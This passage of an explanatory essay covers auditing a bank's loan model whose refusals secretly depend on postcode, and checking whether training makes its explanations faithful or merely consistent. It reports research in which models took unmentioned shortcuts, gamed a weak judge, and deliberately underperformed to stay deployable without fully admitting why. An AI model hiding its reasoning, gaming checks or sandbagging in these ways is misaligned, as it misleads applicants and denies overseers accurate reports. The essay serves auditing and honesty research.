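| PEX training | Explanations | The answer | A stronger argument for refusal, probably still about debts |
| Attribution training | Explanations, and answers if the trained model decides | The input words behind the answer | The explanation draws on the postcode but may not call it a reason |
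| Ignoring a cue | Reasoning and answers | The output without the cue | The postcode loses some or all of its influence |
| Admitting a cue | Reasoning | The answer without the cue | The reasoning names the postcode |
| Explanation training on rules | Stated rules | Decisions | The rule mentions postcodes or becomes too narrow to conflict with them |
| Behaviour training on rules | Decisions | Stated rules | Debts decide |
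| Predicting edits | Yes-or-no predictions | The measured effect of the edit | The model predicts that a southern postcode would bring approval |

The bank may lawfully consider Ana's debts, so it needs an explanation that reports their influence accurately. But it needs to remove the postcode's influence, because a letter that named her postcode would help her challenge the refusal but would not make it lawful. Deleting the postcode field would be simpler than any training, although a street name could still reveal where she lives.

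The bank could also combine methods that report an influence with methods that remove it. It could first train a copy of the model to predict the effect of edits, and use the predictions to decide which fields to test. It could then correct the decisions. In any case, it should keep the original model, because testing a corrected model that bases its decisions on debts would not reveal why the original refused Ana.

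## Checking corrected explanations before relying on them

Suppose the bank trains its model on pairs of letters until the contradictions nearly disappear. Its explanations may now be accurate, or it may have learned to give debts as the reason in every letter. An auditor who reads only the new letters can't tell which has happened, and there are good arguments for expecting either.

### The truth or a fixed story

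A model that invents a new reason for each applicant has to keep those reasons consistent with one another. Training may compare any two letters, and a set of 100 contains 4,950 pairs. A model that reports how it decided avoids this problem as long as it applies one rule to everyone, because accurate accounts of the same rule don't conflict. Training could therefore push a model towards true explanations simply because they are the easiest to keep consistent.

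In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for training models to admit misconduct in a report separate from their answer. The argument allows for mistakes by the judge model that scores the reports. If the judge accepts false denials half the time, admitting the misconduct still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time. It usually should, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

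But this argument is about elaborate lies, and the false explanation the bank is most likely to get is simple. The table compares four ways the model could explain refusals that really depend on the postcode.

| Account | Compared with other letters | Compared with other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A new reason for each applicant | Often conflicts | Often conflicts |
| "Debts above 35% of income" every time | Agrees | Conflicts with Ben's approval |
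| "Overall profile" every time | Agrees | Cannot conflict |
| The postcode | Agrees | Agrees |

Training that compares letters only with each other penalises only explanations invented case by case. If it also compares letters with decisions, it penalises the fixed story about debts too, but it could still produce either the true explanation or one too vague to test.

Training also makes the absence of contradictions less informative. In the earlier Bayesian example, ten clean tests were strong evidence against made-up explanations because such explanations conflicted in 30% of tests. If training cuts that rate to 5%, the same as for faithful explanations, ten clean tests do not change the odds.

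### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A Google training run shows how training can change what a model mentions more than what it does. In that run, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

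Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. The unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement of 61%.

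The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. But that run was small and not for a production model, and Google analysed it afterwards rather than designing it as an experiment. Other models might also respond differently. Cheng notes that Gemini models, even weaker ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which may make it easier for them to leave something out.

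Training for consistency penalizes only conflicts, whereas Google's accidental penalty fell on reasoning that openly discussed a shortcut, so the model was penalized for honesty. If the bank's model cited the postcode in every refusal that depended on it, none of those letters would contradict another, and the model would not be penalized for being honest. Google's penalty also applied to reasoning written before the answer, while the bank's letters are written after the decision.

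The difference can disappear if the bank compares the letters with the wrong texts. Suppose it requires every letter to agree with its lending policy, which states that the bank does not consider where applicants live. It would then penalize a letter that truthfully cites Ana's postcode, because that contradicts the policy, but not a letter that falsely cites her debts. The bank would be repeating Google's mistake. It should use the policy to correct decisions, and compare the letters with the model's actual decisions.

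### Rewarding a separate report for honesty alone

Developers can also try to reward models for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task can earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

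OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, for example, that share would be about 9%. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model had not noticed.

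One experiment tested whether confessions stay honest when the judge is easy to fool. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A judge that was bad at counting scored both the letter and the confession. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted the letters. Yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues think this happened because a judge that can't reliably count the words in a whole letter can still check one sentence that the confession points out.

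The same researchers later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

However, the results got worse on one test, in which the model is told that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. This gives it a motive to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model gave a full confession less often. In most of the failures, which Barak and colleagues call borderline, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. That omission would matter a great deal to the bank, because Ana already knows that the model refused her and needs to know the reason.

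Barak and colleagues also tried confessions on a problem closer to the bank's, where a monitoring model must detect whether a hint or bias influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some the confession helped. They warn that a model may confess honestly about what its developers ask but leave out whatever the developers did not know to ask about.

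OpenAI tested the model in situations where it was tempted to misbehave in its answers but had nothing to gain from a dishonest confession. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model that does benefit from hiding its reasons. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and plans to repeat it on a larger scale.

The bank would also have trouble building a judge for confessions. A judge can count the words in a sentence, but it can't tell from Ana's file whether her postcode influenced the decision. "Her debt payments are 40% of her income" is true and looks like a sufficient reason, while "her postcode counted against her" has no visible proof. If the judge accepted the debt reason 90% of the time and the postcode reason 40% of the time, a reward intended for honesty would train the model to cite debts. The bank could prevent this by also giving the judge the result of running Ana's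 file with a southern postcode, which would make it easy to verify an admission or refute a false denial.

### Keep the uncorrected model

Before any training starts, the bank should store a copy of the model, its instructions and settings, and a large sample of its decisions and explanations, including the contradictory pairs and the requests that produced them. The old contradictions are the evidence of what was wrong, so without these records nobody can later tell whether training corrected the problem or only hid it.

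The auditor can then repeat the old requests on the new model and check how each contradiction disappeared. In Ana's case, the old model described her debts as too high in one letter and as manageable in another. The new one might describe them as too high both times, stop mentioning them, cite only her "overall profile", or approve her. All four outcomes would lower the contradiction rate equally.

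### Use tests that played no part in the training

A model can improve on the measure used to train it without improving in any other way. If the bank trained on reworded requests, the auditor should test with reversed questions, altered files or an adversarial search. Admoni and colleagues found that their gains on one attribution method did not carry over to others. They also point out that an explanation can strongly support its answer under PEX even when the two depend on different parts of the input. An auditor should therefore use attributions to check a model trained on PEX, and use a different attribution method or altered inputs to check a model trained on attributions.

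The judge should also differ from the one used in training. In OpenAI's experiment with word counts, the weak judge used in training rated the answers as improving, while a stronger evaluator found that they had become worse. A consistency score from the bank's own training judge could mislead an auditor in the same way, for example if that judge never detects a conflict between two percentages.

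The auditor should also hold some tests back. If the bank retrains its model until the model passes a test, that test has in effect become part of the training. A final round of new questions, perhaps on a subject the training never covered, such as irregular income, would give a fairer result.

### Compare the decisions

Training a model to explain itself can change how it answers. Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied self-report fine-tuning, a method of improving honesty that trains a model on conversations in which it answers a factual question, lying half the time, and then says whether it lied. They found that the model also made more factual mistakes on similar questions after this training. Ordinary consistency training may not have the same effect, because these conversations contained deliberate lies. However, several of the methods described above also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

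The bank should therefore run the same past applications through both versions and compare the decisions person by person. If each version approves 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, 200 people may still have gained a loan and 200 others lost one. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, so the bank also needs to run the old version twice. If its two runs disagree about 250 applicants, chance could explain most of the 400 changes but probably not all.

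The auditor should then test both versions of the model on copies of files that differ only in postcode. If the postcode still changes the decisions and the new letters never mention it, training has made the explanations consistent but false. If the decisions now depend on debts and not on the postcode, the new letters may be accurate because the decisions have changed to match them.

### Retrain only the explainer

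The bank can avoid unwanted changes to its decisions by leaving the deciding model alone and training a copy to write the letters. Admoni and colleagues compared three arrangements that an auditor could reuse:

| Decides | Explains | What a difference from the row above reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | |
| Original model | Trained copy | The new explanations alone |
| Trained copy | Trained copy | Changes in the decisions, and in explanations of them |

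This arrangement also makes improvements easier to interpret. Because the deciding model stays fixed, a closer match between the letters and the decisions can't be due to a change in how the model decides.

The disadvantage is that the explainer is no longer quite the model that made the decision. Barak and colleagues note that a model confessing to its own actions can draw on the internal values behind its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, though they have not yet measured how much this access improves confessions. A retrained copy computes somewhat different values when it reads Ana's file. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations had a small advantage over substitutes, even those from stronger models. A retrained copy is much closer to the original than a model from another family, so the loss is probably even smaller. The auditor can measure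 it by comparing how well each version's letters predict the original model's decisions.

### Fewer contradictions, but no more information

The following figures are invented. The bank retrains only its explainer. For each of 1,000 stored decisions, the auditor collects two letters from the old explainer and two from the new one, then counts how often each explainer's two letters contradict each other. A predictor also uses the letters to guess the deciding model's answers to 1,000 related files. The simulatability gain is the share of prediction errors that the letters remove.

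| | Old explainer | New explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with contradictory letters | 9% | 2% |
| Predictor's accuracy without letters | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Predictor's accuracy with letters | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| Simulatability gain | 25.0% | 25.4% |

The fall in contradictions is real, at 7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2. The gain has hardly changed. With the new letters, the predictor corrected its earlier errors on 41 files but made new errors on 40, so the true change in the gain could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 7. The test rules out a large improvement but could have missed a small one. Narrowing the margin of error on this change to 3 points would take about 4,400 related files.

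The auditor can find out why the gain stayed the same by rereading the 90 cases in which the old letters conflicted.

| What the new letters do | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both blame debts, without stating a limit | 50 |
| Both cite the applicant's "overall profile" | 15 |
| Both state one definite standard, which fits the model's other decisions | 7 |
| They still contradict each other | 18 |

The training removed 72 of the old contradictions and two new ones appeared elsewhere, leaving 20 in total, or 2%. But only 7 of the 72 corrected cases now have letters that give a reader more information about how the model decides.

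The bank has also lost a warning sign. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants live in the north. The old letters contradicted each other for 54 of them, or 18%, and for 36 of the 700 southern applicants, or 5%. That difference would have led an auditor to ask what was unusual about northern files. With the new explainer, the contradiction rate is 2% in both areas, although the deciding model handles northern applications exactly as before.

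### What would count as repair

The bank and the auditor should agree on a standard before training begins, so that nobody can choose the most flattering measure afterwards. The standard should require fewer contradictions on tests that the training did not use, and a rise in the simulatability gain that exceeds its margin of error. In the example, a rise from 25% to 35% would be large enough, and would mean the predictor's accuracy with letters had reached 81.8%. If the gain rose that much while contradictions stayed at 9%, the new letters would still be more useful to an auditor than the ones in the table.

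The explanations must also improve for pairs of files that differ only in postcode, because a good average can hide misleading explanations of those cases. If the bank has also corrected the decisions, the letters no longer need to mention the postcode, but tests on the paired files must show that the postcode no longer changes the decisions.

The bank can also test the training method on a model whose real reason for its decisions is known. It could train a spare copy of its model to decline every application whose reference number ends in 7, and to blame debts in the letters. It would then apply the planned consistency training without mentioning reference numbers. If the letters begin to cite the final digit, the method can uncover at least one hidden rule. If they keep blaming debts and stop contradicting each other, the method makes false explanations consistent, and the bank should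 not use it to correct its letters to applicants.
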